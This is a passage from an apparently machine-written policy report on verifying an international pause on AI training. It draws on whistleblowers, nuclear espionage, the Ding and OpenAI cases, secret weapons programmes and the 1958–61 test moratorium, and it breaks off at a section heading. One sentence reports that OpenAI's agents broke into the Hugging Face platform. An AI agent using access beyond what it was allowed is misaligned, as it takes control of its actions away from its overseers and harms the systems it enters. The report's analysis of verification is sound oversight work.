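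Volkswagen employees kept the company's diesel fraud secret for years. In 2006 its engineers began to design software that recognised an official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust properly only during the test. The company installed such software in about 11 million cars. University researchers who measured the exhaust on ordinary roads reported excess pollution in 2014, and regulators then pressed the company for an explanation. According to Volkswagen's American plea agreement, an employee told Californian officials the truth in August 2015, against supervisors' instructions. If 50 people had known for nine years, the model would put the chance of a leak at only 36%, so the long silence needs no special explanation. The employee came forward after outsiders had measurements that the company could not explain away, which gives verifiers a reason to interview staff both before and after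 finding physical evidence.

### What two sources revealed and what it cost them

Mordechai Vanunu worked for about nine years as a technician at Dimona, the site in the Negev desert where Israel produces plutonium for nuclear weapons. American inspectors had visited Dimona in the 1960s without finding the underground plant that separates the plutonium. Vanunu photographed the plant and took his story to *The Sunday Times* in London. The paper had fallen for forged Hitler diaries three years earlier, so it had nuclear experts question him at length. They concluded that Israel had enough material for 100 to 200 weapons, several times the usual estimates. The article appeared in October 1986, almost 20 years after Israel is thought to have built its first bombs.

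Vanunu was by then a prisoner. An Israeli agent had lured him from London to Rome, where others drugged him and put him on a ship to Israel. A court convicted him of treason and espionage, and he served 18 years, more than 11 of them in solitary confinement. Israel has restricted his travel and contact with foreigners since his release in 2004. His evidence was persuasive because experts could check it against what they knew of plutonium production. An engineer reporting secret training could offer similar detail, such as the number of chips, the layout of the network and the logs of the run.

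The second source, Bradley Birkenfeld, was an American banker at UBS in Geneva. UBS later admitted that it had helped American clients hide money from the tax authorities between 2000 and 2007. Birkenfeld went to the US government in 2007. In 2009 UBS paid $780 million and handed over clients' names, which breached Swiss banking secrecy. Prosecutors also charged Birkenfeld, because he had helped a wealthy client evade tax and had not been frank about it, and a judge sentenced him to 40 months in prison. In 2012, soon after his release, the US tax authority paid him a reward of $104 million.

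The people who know most about a violation have often taken part in it, as Birkenfeld had. If a moratorium made forbidden training a crime, the engineers best placed to report it would incriminate themselves by doing so, and they would need immunity at least as much as a reward.

### A secret kept from the public but not from Moscow

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, employed more than 100,000 people at its peak. Most of them did not know what they were making. The public learned of the project only when the United States bombed Hiroshima in August 1945, three years after the army took charge of the work.

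The Soviet government had known about the American atomic bomb project for years before its own first test in 1949. According to *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, spies passed it about 10,000 pages of technical material, including plant designs and methods of enriching uranium. The two most important spies were the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall. The Soviet Union received the design of the plutonium bomb from two spies and copied it for the 1949 test. The second copy gave Soviet leaders confidence that the design was not an American trick. A verifier would want the same assurance before acting on an insider's report, and two sources who don't know of each other are much harder to fake than one.

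The spies went undetected for years. Fuchs began passing secrets in 1941, and British and American intelligence identified him only in 1949, by matching decrypted Soviet cables to his background and movements. He confessed after several interviews in which the investigator let him believe he might keep his job. Hall never faced trial.

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, provides a rough check on the 0.1% used above. Historians have identified at least four Soviet spies there. If about 5,000 people worked at the laboratory for an average of two years each, the rate was 0.04% per person per year. It would be higher if some spies remain unknown, and the estimate covers only leaks to a foreign power. Even Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left Los Alamos on grounds of conscience in 1944 after concluding that Germany would not build a bomb, kept his reasons to himself until after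 the war.

Security at the Manhattan Project was weak for reasons that would also affect a hurried AI project. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* notes that several agencies shared responsibility for catching spies, and that the project could not be choosy about talent because it was scarce during the war. Its leaders also cared more about avoiding scrutiny from Congress than about stopping espionage.

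Most of the spies acted from political conviction. Hall offered to spy at 19 because he did not want the Soviet Union to face blackmail at a peace conference. A researcher on a secret AI project might report it to a rival for a similar reason, to prevent one country from gaining a monopoly. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds nationalism, money and a belief in open science as likely motives for AI spies. It also warns that spying tends to shrink the leader's advantage and raise hostility between competitors. During a moratorium, an insider who proves a violation by handing over code also helps the rival catch up, so *Verifying International Agreements on AI* favours programmes in which staff privately report narrow facts about compliance.

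### Espionage at two AI companies

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft* announced the March 2024 arrest of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer, on four counts of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors said he had moved confidential files to a personal account while secretly working for two Chinese technology companies. The first indictment cited more than 500 files, and a later one cited more than 1,000. The files described the design of Google's own AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one machine, which is the kind of knowledge a large training run requires.

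Ding began copying in May 2022. According to the indictment, he avoided immediate detection by pasting the material into a note-taking program on his work laptop, turning the notes into PDF files and uploading those. Google noticed a later upload in December 2023, questioned him and accepted a signed assurance that he had deleted the files. A few weeks later, Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of an AI start-up, so it searched the network records and found the earlier uploads. A colleague had also been scanning Ding's badge at the office door while he was in China. A federal jury convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft.

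Google, one of the best-equipped companies in the world, took about 19 months to discover the main theft, and did so because Ding made a public appearance. The records that proved the case already existed, but nobody had a reason to read them. A verifier with access to a company's logs could also overlook evidence until a tip or an odd fact showed them where to look.

OpenAI found a listening device much faster, a few days after someone planted it, according to the company. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI discovered the device on 30 September 2026, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference room television. Security footage showed an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, near the room half a dozen times, although he was not authorized to use it. The company installed a camera, which filmed him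 entering the room and checking behind the television, according to the FBI. Agents arrested him on 9 October.

The purpose of the device remains unknown. OpenAI saw no sign that the engineer had taken source code or model parameters. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* (2026) reports prosecutors' allegations that he had been in contact with the Saudi royal family and that a Saudi military official had bought plane tickets for the engineer's wife and son. The defence says the official is a relative of the engineer's wife, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese account of *Wall Street Journal* reporting. The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one charge of intercepting conversations, which carries up to five years in prison.

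In November a judge released Alfozan, who is accused of bugging an OpenAI conference room, on a $1 million bond. His lawyer said in a motion that prosecutors had conceded they had no new evidence of trade-secret theft or of work for the Saudi government, according to CNBC reporting cited in Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). Prosecutors replied that they were still investigating. So far the case supports only the conclusion that a company can find a crude physical device within days. Remembered conversations and photographs of a screen leave much less evidence.

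These thefts and the nuclear cases suggest that secrets often reach other governments before they reach the public. The Soviet government knew about the Manhattan Project years before the American public did, and American intelligence had concluded by 1974 that Israel had nuclear weapons, 12 years before Vanunu's photographs appeared. This pattern may partly reflect selection, since historians can study only the secrets that eventually came out. Ding's conviction does not establish that a competitor ever used the files he stole.

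If the pattern holds for AI, a rival state is likely to be the first to learn of a violation. This would help in a moratorium between two countries that spy on each other. Other countries would gain less, because a government that has penetrated a secret project may stay silent to protect its source or to copy the work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that even if the government does disclose what it knows, third parties will find its intelligence hard to check.

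### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the day after it found the listening device, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Both sides agree that the dismissals took place. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that in September OpenAI's security team asked the three to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The company reportedly suspected them of passing details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, partly in self-deleting messages. An article about OpenAI's Astra model on 1 September had prompted the search for a leak. The dismissals came eight days before the arrest in the bugging case, although Free Press Journal places them after it.

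The request for private messages was reported by the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI does not mention it in the public statements quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). There, the company says that the three broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI has described a pattern of misconduct but disclosed no specific reasons.

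The three deny leaking to the press and give different accounts of what they were told. Wang says OpenAI cited access to an executive's email, which the company had granted for recruiting and failed to remove when asked. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, the evaluator investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. He says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR.

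Outsiders cannot determine which version is right. A company may have good reason to investigate leaks of its designs, and staff who sincerely care about safety can still break a reasonable rule. For a verifier, the effect on the remaining staff matters more. The three wrote in their joint letter that the dismissals were making colleagues afraid to speak. If OpenAI's employees now believe that talking to an approved outside evaluator can get them fired, q has fallen, whatever the company intended. An evaluator embedded in a company that has promised to pause would depend on such conversations.

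### What the law protects in late 2026

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, has protected some whistleblowers since January 2026. A developer may not punish an employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, if the employee has reasonable cause to believe the report is true. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

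The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, which could leave out a data-centre technician who notices an undeclared run. The employee must report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate, so the law does not protect reports to journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. It also applies only to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, so a company could break the stricter moratorium proposals without being covered by it. An older Californian law protects employees generally when they report suspected lawbreaking to the government.

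Breaking a voluntary pause is not in itself illegal, so whether these laws help depends on how the company made its promise. If a large developer wrote the pause into the safety framework that SB 53 requires, breaking it would breach the law, and qualifying employees could report it safely. If the promise appeared only in a blog post, an employee would have to argue that the company had made a materially false statement about how it manages catastrophic risk, or that the secret run was itself a substantial danger. If a listed company falsely told investors that it had stopped training, that might be securities fraud, which employees can report to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

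The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of its AI Act since August 2026. It protects more people than SB 53, including contractors and former employees, and in some circumstances those who go to the press. But the AI Act does not forbid large training runs. It requires developers to notify the European Commission of models above 10^25 FLOP, and its duties mainly concern models offered on the European market. If someone reported a secret model that the company never meant to release, the model might not have broken any EU rule. The Act also exempts military and national security work.

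US Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect employees and contractors who report a violation of federal law or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, health or national security. The second ground could cover reports of a broken pause even if no law required it. Congress had not passed the bill by the start of 2026.

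### False and malicious reports

Stronger protection and larger rewards would also bring in more false reports. If a moratorium pushed 18,000 researchers out of the field and one in a thousand of them wrongly accused someone each year, the verifier would receive 18 false reports a year. At the same rate, a secret project with 1,000 insiders would produce about one true report a year, so a given report would have about a 5% chance of being true.

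That is a better starting point than most physical signals provide, and a report usually contains something to check. If the report names a building, and one independent signal with the likelihood ratio of 19 used earlier also points to that building, the chance that the report is true rises to about 51%. Investigators cannot test a vague report of "a project somewhere in the north" this way, and it deserves little weight.

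Some false reports will be deliberate. A company could accuse a competitor to bring inspectors into its offices, and a state could send a false defector to justify searching a rival's military sites. A violator might plant absurd stories about its own project so that inspectors dismiss true reports about it. The EU directive requires penalties for people who knowingly make false reports, but these will not deter a foreign intelligence service. Paying rewards only after inspectors confirm a violation prevents people from profiting by inventing one, but an honest source may have to wait years for the money.

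Lie detectors are a poor way to distinguish true reports from false ones or to find participants in a secret project. Scher notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that the tests work for screening. In 2003, the US National Research Council gave an example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag almost 1,600 innocent people. Scher would use such tests only to prompt further inquiry.

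### Protecting a source from the state

Whistleblower laws do little to protect someone whose own government runs the secret project. That government can classify the work, treat a report to foreign inspectors as treason and threaten the source's relatives. Vanunu's case shows how far a government may go to pursue someone who has already left the country.

Scher suggests secure anonymous channels, rewards, and asylum that extends to the source's family. The model for rewards is the SEC's programme, which pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty body might have no fines to share, so its members would need to fund rewards in advance. Asylum helps only if the family can leave, and a state running a secret project may watch its staff's relatives to stop them leaving.

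Anonymity is also fragile in a small team. If 50 people know a secret, investigators have only 50 suspects, and the details that make a report convincing narrow the list further. Inspectors could interview everyone at a site in private, so that nobody can tell who talked. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives inspectors the right to interview staff, but representatives of the inspected state may be present. Scher proposes that an official from AI researchers' home country sit in on their interviews, which would protect them from abuse but make a confession very unlikely.

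After the Cold War, Rotblat argued that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should require each country to make reporting violations a legal right and duty of its citizens. In Scher's version for AI, national leaders would publicly declare that joining a secret project is a serious offence, even under orders. One precedent is from 1973, when CIA director James Schlesinger ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. The replies filled almost 700 pages. Unlike Schlesinger, a leader who had approved secret training would not want such reports. A public declaration might still give a doubtful engineer a reason to refuse, and a later government a basis for prosecuting those who gave the orders.

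Automation may weaken all these measures by reducing the number of people who need to know about a project. If AI agents replaced most of a 1,000-person project and left 50 human insiders, the model's estimate of the yearly chance of a leak would fall from 63% to 5%. Scher notes that AI systems are easy to copy and harder to detect than human researchers. At declared companies, inspectors could partly make up for the loss of human sources by monitoring the AI agents closely, which raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people. A hidden project would not admit inspectors, but it would still need people to build the site, supply its power and replace broken chips. These workers might not know what the machines were computing, but any of them could tell an inspector where the site is.

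## How secret weapons programmes were found

Several governments have secretly broken arms-control treaties they had joined, or secretly built what they were supposed to declare. Former insiders, inspectors and historians have since worked out roughly when the secret work began and how others learned of it. In the five cases below, it was discovered by intelligence agencies, defectors or dissidents, and never by inspectors on routine visits.

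| Secret work | Treaty | Work began | Others found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention | Already under way when the treaty took effect in March 1975 | October 1989 | 14 years 7 months |
| Iraqi uranium enrichment | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1982 | June 1991 | About 9 years |
| Syrian reactor | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 2001 | Spring 2007 | About 6 years |
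| Iranian enrichment plant at Fordow | Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 2006 | September 2009 at the latest | At most about 3 years |
| Iranian enrichment plant at Natanz | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 2000 or 2001 | August 2002 at the latest | 1 to 2½ years |

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most of its members to build nuclear weapons and requires them to declare their nuclear material to the IAEA. How long a secret programme took to find depends on what one counts as its start. Iran had been working on centrifuges since 1985, so the delay before its Natanz enrichment plant was exposed in 2002 could equally be counted as 17 years.

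The median delay is six years. A violator who needs 18 to 30 months to build a data centre and 290 days to train a model would finish in 28 to 40 months, and only the two Iranian plants came to light that fast. A violator who already had the building would need only the 290 days, and none of the five was found that quickly. Slow detection was still good enough in Iraq, Iran and Syria, because making the material for a bomb took them longer than it took their rivals to notice.

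### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Two years after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an organisation that made vaccines and other civilian products while secretly developing plague, anthrax and other diseases as weapons. The convention had no inspectors. A member could complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

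The first strong sign of the Soviet biological weapons programme was an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States accused the Soviet Union the next year of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found that plausible. President Boris Yeltsin did not admit that the military was responsible until 1992. Two years later, a team led by the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson published a map showing that nearly all the victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory on the same day.

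Satellites had photographed suspicious Soviet buildings, but from above a germ-weapons plant looks like a vaccine factory. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, settled the matter when he defected, contacting British officials during a trip to France in October 1989. British and American experts visited four of the programme's sites in January 1991. Their hosts, who had had time to clear away evidence, denied everything. The visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived, but the best confirmation came from another defector, Biopreparat's deputy head Ken Alibek, in 1992.

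Biopreparat employed perhaps 30,000 people at its peak. Even if it averaged only 10,000, one important defector in 14.6 years is a rate of one per 146,000 person-years. That is about 1/150 of the 0.1% a year used earlier to estimate leaks. Many staff did not know the purpose of their work, few could travel, and intelligence agencies may have had sources they never disclosed. Still, a closed state kept a very large programme mostly secret for 14 years, so estimates of leaks should not rely on the number of insiders alone.

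### What inspectors and satellites missed in Iraq, Iran and Syria

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enriching uranium, which needs no reactor. IAEA inspectors continued to visit the country's main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, about twice a year, but they checked only the material Iraq had declared and did not enter the other buildings. Iraq's main method used calutrons, huge electromagnets that the United States had used in the 1940s and then abandoned, and few analysts were looking for them. At Tarmiya, the largest calutron plant, Iraq buried the cables that carried electricity from a distant substation.

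American analysts also misjudged how Iraq would try to build a bomb. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) cites a 1983 CIA report in which analysts identified no weapons programme and thought Iraq would need a foreign reactor to get a bomb by the 1990s. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list. Inspectors with sweeping powers from the Security Council later identified more than 20. An Iraqi defector pointed them to the calutrons, and in June 1991 they photographed lorries carrying the equipment away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

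An Iranian dissident group announced the existence of the secret Iranian plant at Natanz in August 2002. Mauricio Baker, in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, finds it more convincing that American intelligence had already told the IAEA about it. Building the plant in secret may not have been illegal, because the version of the rules Iran then followed required it to report a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. Iran's clear breaches were its undeclared uranium imports and experiments. A moratorium that made owners declare a data centre only when they switched it on would have the same gap, since they would not have to tell verifiers about it during construction.

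Fordow was a smaller plant, in tunnels on a military base near Qom. Iran disclosed it to the IAEA in September 2009, reportedly after learning that Western agencies had found it, and American officials said they had been watching it for several years. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for about one bomb a year, so its size was evidence that it was meant for weapons. Inspectors could not infer the purpose of a secret data centre from its size, because companies use data centres of every size for lawful work.

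In Syria, the builders disguised a reactor as an ordinary square building near the Euphrates. It had no visible power lines and no cooling tower, because underground pipes carried river water in and out. American analysts had noticed the building on satellite images but could not tell what it was for. Israel had reportedly been rechecking its old intelligence since it failed to notice Libya's purchases from the Khan network. In spring 2007 it obtained photographs taken inside the building, reportedly by copying the computer of a Syrian official who was visiting Vienna, and bombed the site that September. The IAEA learned of the reactor only after the bombing, and took until 2011 to conclude that the building had "very likely" been a reactor.

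North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon shows the same gap between finding a building and understanding its purpose. According to Miller, construction began in 1980 and the United States spotted it in 1982. American analysts realised in 1984 that the reactor suited plutonium production, and in 1989 they became convinced that North Korea wanted weapons. A verifier who finds an unexplained data centre would likewise still have to work out what it is for.

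### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

The closest precedent for a declared halt to AI training is the nuclear testing moratorium that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union observed for almost three years without a treaty. In August 1958 President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from 31 October, when talks on a permanent ban would open in Geneva. Britain made the same offer. The Soviet Union had announced a halt in March, just after finishing a long series of tests, but had since resumed testing. It tested twice more in the first days of November and then stopped.

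The promises not to test weakened over time. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing and promised only to announce it beforehand. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promised not to test unless the Western powers did so first. France, which had promised nothing, exploded its first bomb in February 1960 and three more by April 1961. Because France was an American ally, the Soviet Union could treat these tests as releasing it from its promise.

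All sides could detect a large explosion in the open air. It creates radioactive debris, which aircraft can collect on filters thousands of kilometres away, and a pressure wave that barometers record. The United States had detected the first Soviet test this way within days in 1949. Underground tests were harder to identify, because their debris stays in the rock and their tremors resemble those of earthquakes.

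In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva and designed a network of 160 to 170 stations on land and about ten ships. They expected it to identify most underground explosions above five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. They had data from only one fully contained underground test. New American tests that autumn produced weaker signals than they had assumed, and American experts raised the limit to about 20 kilotons. In 1959 the physicist Albert Latter calculated that someone could muffle an explosion by a factor of about 300 by setting it off in a very large cavity. (An American experiment in 1966 achieved a factor of about 70.)

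These findings made visits to the sites of unexplained tremors more important. The United States wanted around 20 visits a year, while the Soviet Union offered three and suspected the inspectors of being spies. The talks stalled, and nobody built the network. AI verification could run into similar trouble, because a few experiments on evasion may make a threshold look much less enforceable than it did when negotiators chose it.

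The moratorium also left it unclear whether very small nuclear experiments were allowed. In 1960 and 1961, scientists at Los Alamos secretly carried out about 35 experiments in which a small amount of plutonium or uranium briefly began a chain reaction. Each released nuclear energy equivalent to no more than a few pounds of TNT. The American government considered these safety experiments rather than weapons tests. No Soviet instrument could have detected them, and the public did not learn of them until the 1980s. AI experiments far below a training threshold would raise the same problem, because each side would decide for itself which ones kept to the spirit of its promise.

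On 10 July 1961 Khrushchev told his leading weapons scientists that tests would resume in the autumn. The physicist Andrei Sakharov objected, and Khrushchev publicly rebuked him. The Soviet government announced its decision on 31 August and resumed testing the next day. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history, at about 50 megatons.

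American officials had suspected that the Soviet Union might be testing underground in secret. That summer, a panel of scientists under Wolfgang Panofsky concluded that secret tests were possible but that there was no evidence of any. Meanwhile, Soviet crews were preparing for permitted tests, and President John F. Kennedy learned of the decision to resume testing from a Soviet broadcast. A spy at the 10 July meeting could have given him at most 53 days' warning.

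The United States was less ready. It managed a small underground test on 15 September but did not begin a large atmospheric series until April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet Union. In March 1962, Kennedy said the experience was reason "never to offer again an uninspected moratorium". He also doubted that a free society could keep its best scientists preparing for tests that might never happen.

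The main lesson for a halt to AI training is that a state could prepare lawfully and then leave the agreement. Under most proposals, it could buy chips, collect data and test methods on small models during the halt. After leaving, it could finish a run of 10^25 FLOP on 10,000 H100s in 29 days, before a rival whose researchers had moved to other work could restart. Perfect detection of forbidden training would not prevent this, so the parties would also need to limit preparation or require long notice before withdrawal.

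An AI moratorium would also be harder to monitor than a ban on atmospheric bomb tests, which can be detected around the world, because a training run can begin and end without any outside sign. In 1963 the three powers dealt with their disagreement by banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which they could all monitor, and leaving underground tests legal. Seismology later became much better at detecting underground tests. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes today's network of about 300 sensors, which detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

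### Studies of many programmes, and the ones nobody found

A handful of cases cannot provide a reliable detection rate. The larger studies measure something slightly different, namely whether analysts judged a country's nuclear progress correctly. Miller examined 60 declassified American assessments of 15 countries that were pursuing nuclear weapons, using data that Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount had collected. He separated countries that had a nuclear power reactor, or were building one, from those that did not. The percentages he gives correspond to these numbers:

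| Assessment of the weapons programme | With civilian reactors (27) | Without (33) |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 4 (14.8%) | 17 (51.5%) |
| About right | 10 (37%) | 11 (33.3%) |
| Too high | 13 (48.1%) | 5 (15.2%) |

Analysts were right about equally often for countries with and without a visible nuclear industry. But a visible industry gave them something to watch and led them to suspect too much, while they tended to overlook countries without one. This suggests that rivals would overestimate the AI work of companies with famous data centres and underestimate that of a state that has none. The sample is small, and repeated assessments of the same country are not independent. Miller also warns that governments choose what to declassify and may hold back their worst failures.

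Analysts can improve with practice. In a later study of close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966, Miller (2021) found that nearly 80% of the testable predictions were correct, and that accuracy rose sharply after the poor results of the late 1950s. But *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*, which compares American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, found that more information about a country's intentions did not in itself make analysts more accurate. In 1969 British intelligence promised ministers six months' warning of an Indian test in the atmosphere, though it added that India could prepare a simple demonstration at short notice. India exploded its first device underground in May 1974, and the British had given no such warning. Good Authority points out that prediction is difficult partly because a country's own leaders may not yet know whether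 they want a bomb.

Kemp (2014) is the most pessimistic. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, he studies the history of the gas centrifuge in 20 countries and argues that nearly any state could now build a basic one without foreign help, and that a secret programme would be enormously difficult to detect. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), 14 countries had obtained centrifuges with minimal staff and equipment. Miller adds that most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected. A small centrifuge plant needs little power and no reactor, so it is more like a cluster of 80 chips than a large data centre.

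None of these studies can include a programme that nobody ever found. Suppose that outsiders discover 10% of the remaining secret programmes each year. The average delay before discovery is then ten years. But a historian who looks back ten years after the programmes began will see only the 63% that have been discovered, with an average delay of 4.2 years, and will conclude that detection is more than twice as fast as it is.

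Some undetected programmes become known later, when a government changes or gives up its weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* lists South Africa, Brazil and Yugoslavia among the countries that revealed secret work for such reasons. Baker doubts that many completed arsenals remain unknown, since a state that wants to deter its enemies or gain prestige has a reason to reveal its bomb. That argument is much weaker for AI, because a model can be useful even if no rival knows it exists.

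One way around the blind spot is to work out how much a violator could hide. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, did this for nuclear weapons, estimating the largest undeclared stockpile or production effort that might escape detection. An AI verifier could do the same for chips and state the result in FLOP per year, so the parties could compare it with the threshold.

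### A model of hiding against finding

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model a race between technologies that help a state build a bomb in secret, such as 3D printing and AI, and technologies that help others detect it. Each side has a score. The hiders start at 20 and grow along a curve that levels off at 120. The detectors start at 50 and improve in steps, because governments have usually upgraded detection only after a crisis. The gap is the hiders' score minus the detectors', and the chance of detecting an attempt is

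0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

This is 98% when the detectors lead by ten points, 55% when the scores are equal and 12% when the hiders lead by ten. The model assumes 0.05 secret attempts a year. With the slowest growth, in which the hiders' technology initially doubles every three years, they overtake the detectors after about 6.3 years. The expected number of undetected attempts in a decade is then roughly the attempts per year, times the years in which the hiders lead, times the 90% chance of escaping:

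0.05 × 3.7 × 0.9 ≈ 0.17

That corresponds to a 16% chance of at least one undetected attempt. Allison and Herzog also consider faster growth, states that make more attempts as detection gets harder, and a "moonshot" of three large, early upgrades to detection.

| Hiders' technology doubles every | Ordinary upgrades, constant attempts | Ordinary upgrades, attempts rise | Moonshot, attempts rise |
|---|---|---|---|
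| 36 months | 16% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 76% | 59% |

Allison and Herzog conclude that early investment in detection is worthwhile unless the hiders' technology grows very fast, in which case governments would do better to restrict the technology or reduce states' desire for a bomb. They also find that upgrading detection two years earlier can reduce risk more than making the upgrade twice as large.

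The starting scores are judgements, and Allison and Herzog offer the model to structure the argument, not as a forecast. Some results depend heavily on the end date chosen. In the best case, with the moonshot and slow growth, the detectors lead by only about two points after ten years. Without further upgrades, the hiders would overtake them four months later, so the investment mostly postpones the risk.

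The attempt rate has the same limitation as the historical studies, because it is checked only against programmes that were discovered. Allison and Herzog assume that each of about ten capable states has a 0.5% chance of starting a secret programme each year, which gives a total of about 0.05 programmes a year. They compare this with the four programmes uncovered since 1991. Two of those began before 1991, leaving two in 34 years, or about 0.06 a year. If only half of all attempts were discovered, the true rate would be twice that.

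A moratorium on AI training would face a similar problem, because training methods would improve steadily while inspection powers would grow only when governments agreed to expand them.

### Whether AI is more like uranium or germs

Enriching uranium releases tiny particles that settle on walls and floors, and a laboratory can measure how enriched they are. In 2003 inspectors found enriched particles at Kalaye Electric, a workshop where Iran had tested centrifuges, even though Iran had renovated the rooms before letting them take samples. But part of this evidence had an innocent explanation, because most of the highly enriched uranium had apparently arrived on second-hand parts from Pakistan.

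Training leaves no comparable trace. A finished run produces a file and some logs, which the owner can move or erase, and an inspector cannot swab a chip to learn what it computed last year. In this respect a data centre resembles the Soviet institutes, where staff could sterilise a tank that had held plague and then use it to make vaccines. The verifier has to be present during training, have trustworthy records of it, or find someone who knows about it and is willing to talk.

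But large-scale training also needs scarce chips, whereas a biologist can grow a few cells into tonnes of germ-weapon material with ordinary equipment. A ban at 10^27 FLOP therefore has much in common with nuclear control, since a violator needs tens of thousands of controlled chips and a large supply of power. A ban at 10^24 FLOP, which 80 chips can exceed in a year, is closer to the problem of biological weapons, where the record of detecting secret programmes is much worse.

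### What carries over from nuclear inspections

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker is cautiously optimistic about verification. He compares three kinds of agreement and finds that the strongest verification system of each kind has had no known major failure. The weaker systems did fail. Ordinary IAEA safeguards missed secret facilities in Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria. Negotiators had designed these safeguards to check declared sites, apparently expecting intelligence agencies to find undeclared ones.

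After Iraq, the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that lets inspectors visit almost any suspicious place in a country that accepts it. Baker acknowledges that this stronger system is nearly untested, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme under it. The system is also slow. In 2021 the IAEA was still evaluating whether there was undeclared nuclear activity in 60 of the 132 countries that had both the Additional Protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force.

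Like weapons inspectors, AI inspectors would need tips and the right to visit undeclared sites as well as declared ones. The IAEA has investigated undeclared facilities in four countries, in three of them (Syria, North Korea and Iran) mainly because of intelligence from member states. An AI inspectorate without such help would probably find little. Intelligence agencies also need inspectors, to convince other countries that their findings are true.

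States have also accepted surprisingly intrusive arms control measures. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missiles were, so there is precedent for asking states to disclose where their data centres are. They allowed inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones, and Baker recommends starting AI verification in the same way, with a limited system that the parties can expand quickly. Cost need not be an obstacle, since the IAEA spent about $150 million on verification in 2022, roughly the price of 5,000 H100s.

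Other parts of the nuclear record are less helpful. Besides the lack of residues, Baker notes that nuclear inspectors never had to judge software or find out what a computer had been doing. Nuclear negotiators had also seen what the bomb could do. In 2023 many governments still considered the dangers of AI speculative, so they would have been less willing to pay for checks or put up with them. The main advantage for AI verification is the small number of chipmakers.

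Baker's proposal relies on monitoring mechanisms in the chips themselves and on methods that let inspectors check them without seeing the owner's data. He argues that if engineers develop these in time, the remaining difficulties are no greater than those that nuclear negotiators overcame. The nuclear precedent gives reason to worry about the timing, since the IAEA approved the Additional Protocol in 1997, six years after inspectors discovered how much they had missed in Iraq.

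## False alarms in arms control and how they were settled

Governments that overlooked real weapons programmes have also reported violations that never happened. In each of the four cases below, one country suspected another on evidence that turned out to be wrong or is still ambiguous. The doubt lasted 80 days in the shortest case and has lasted more than 40 years in the longest, and one of the errors helped start a war.

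### A tremor near Novaya Zemlya

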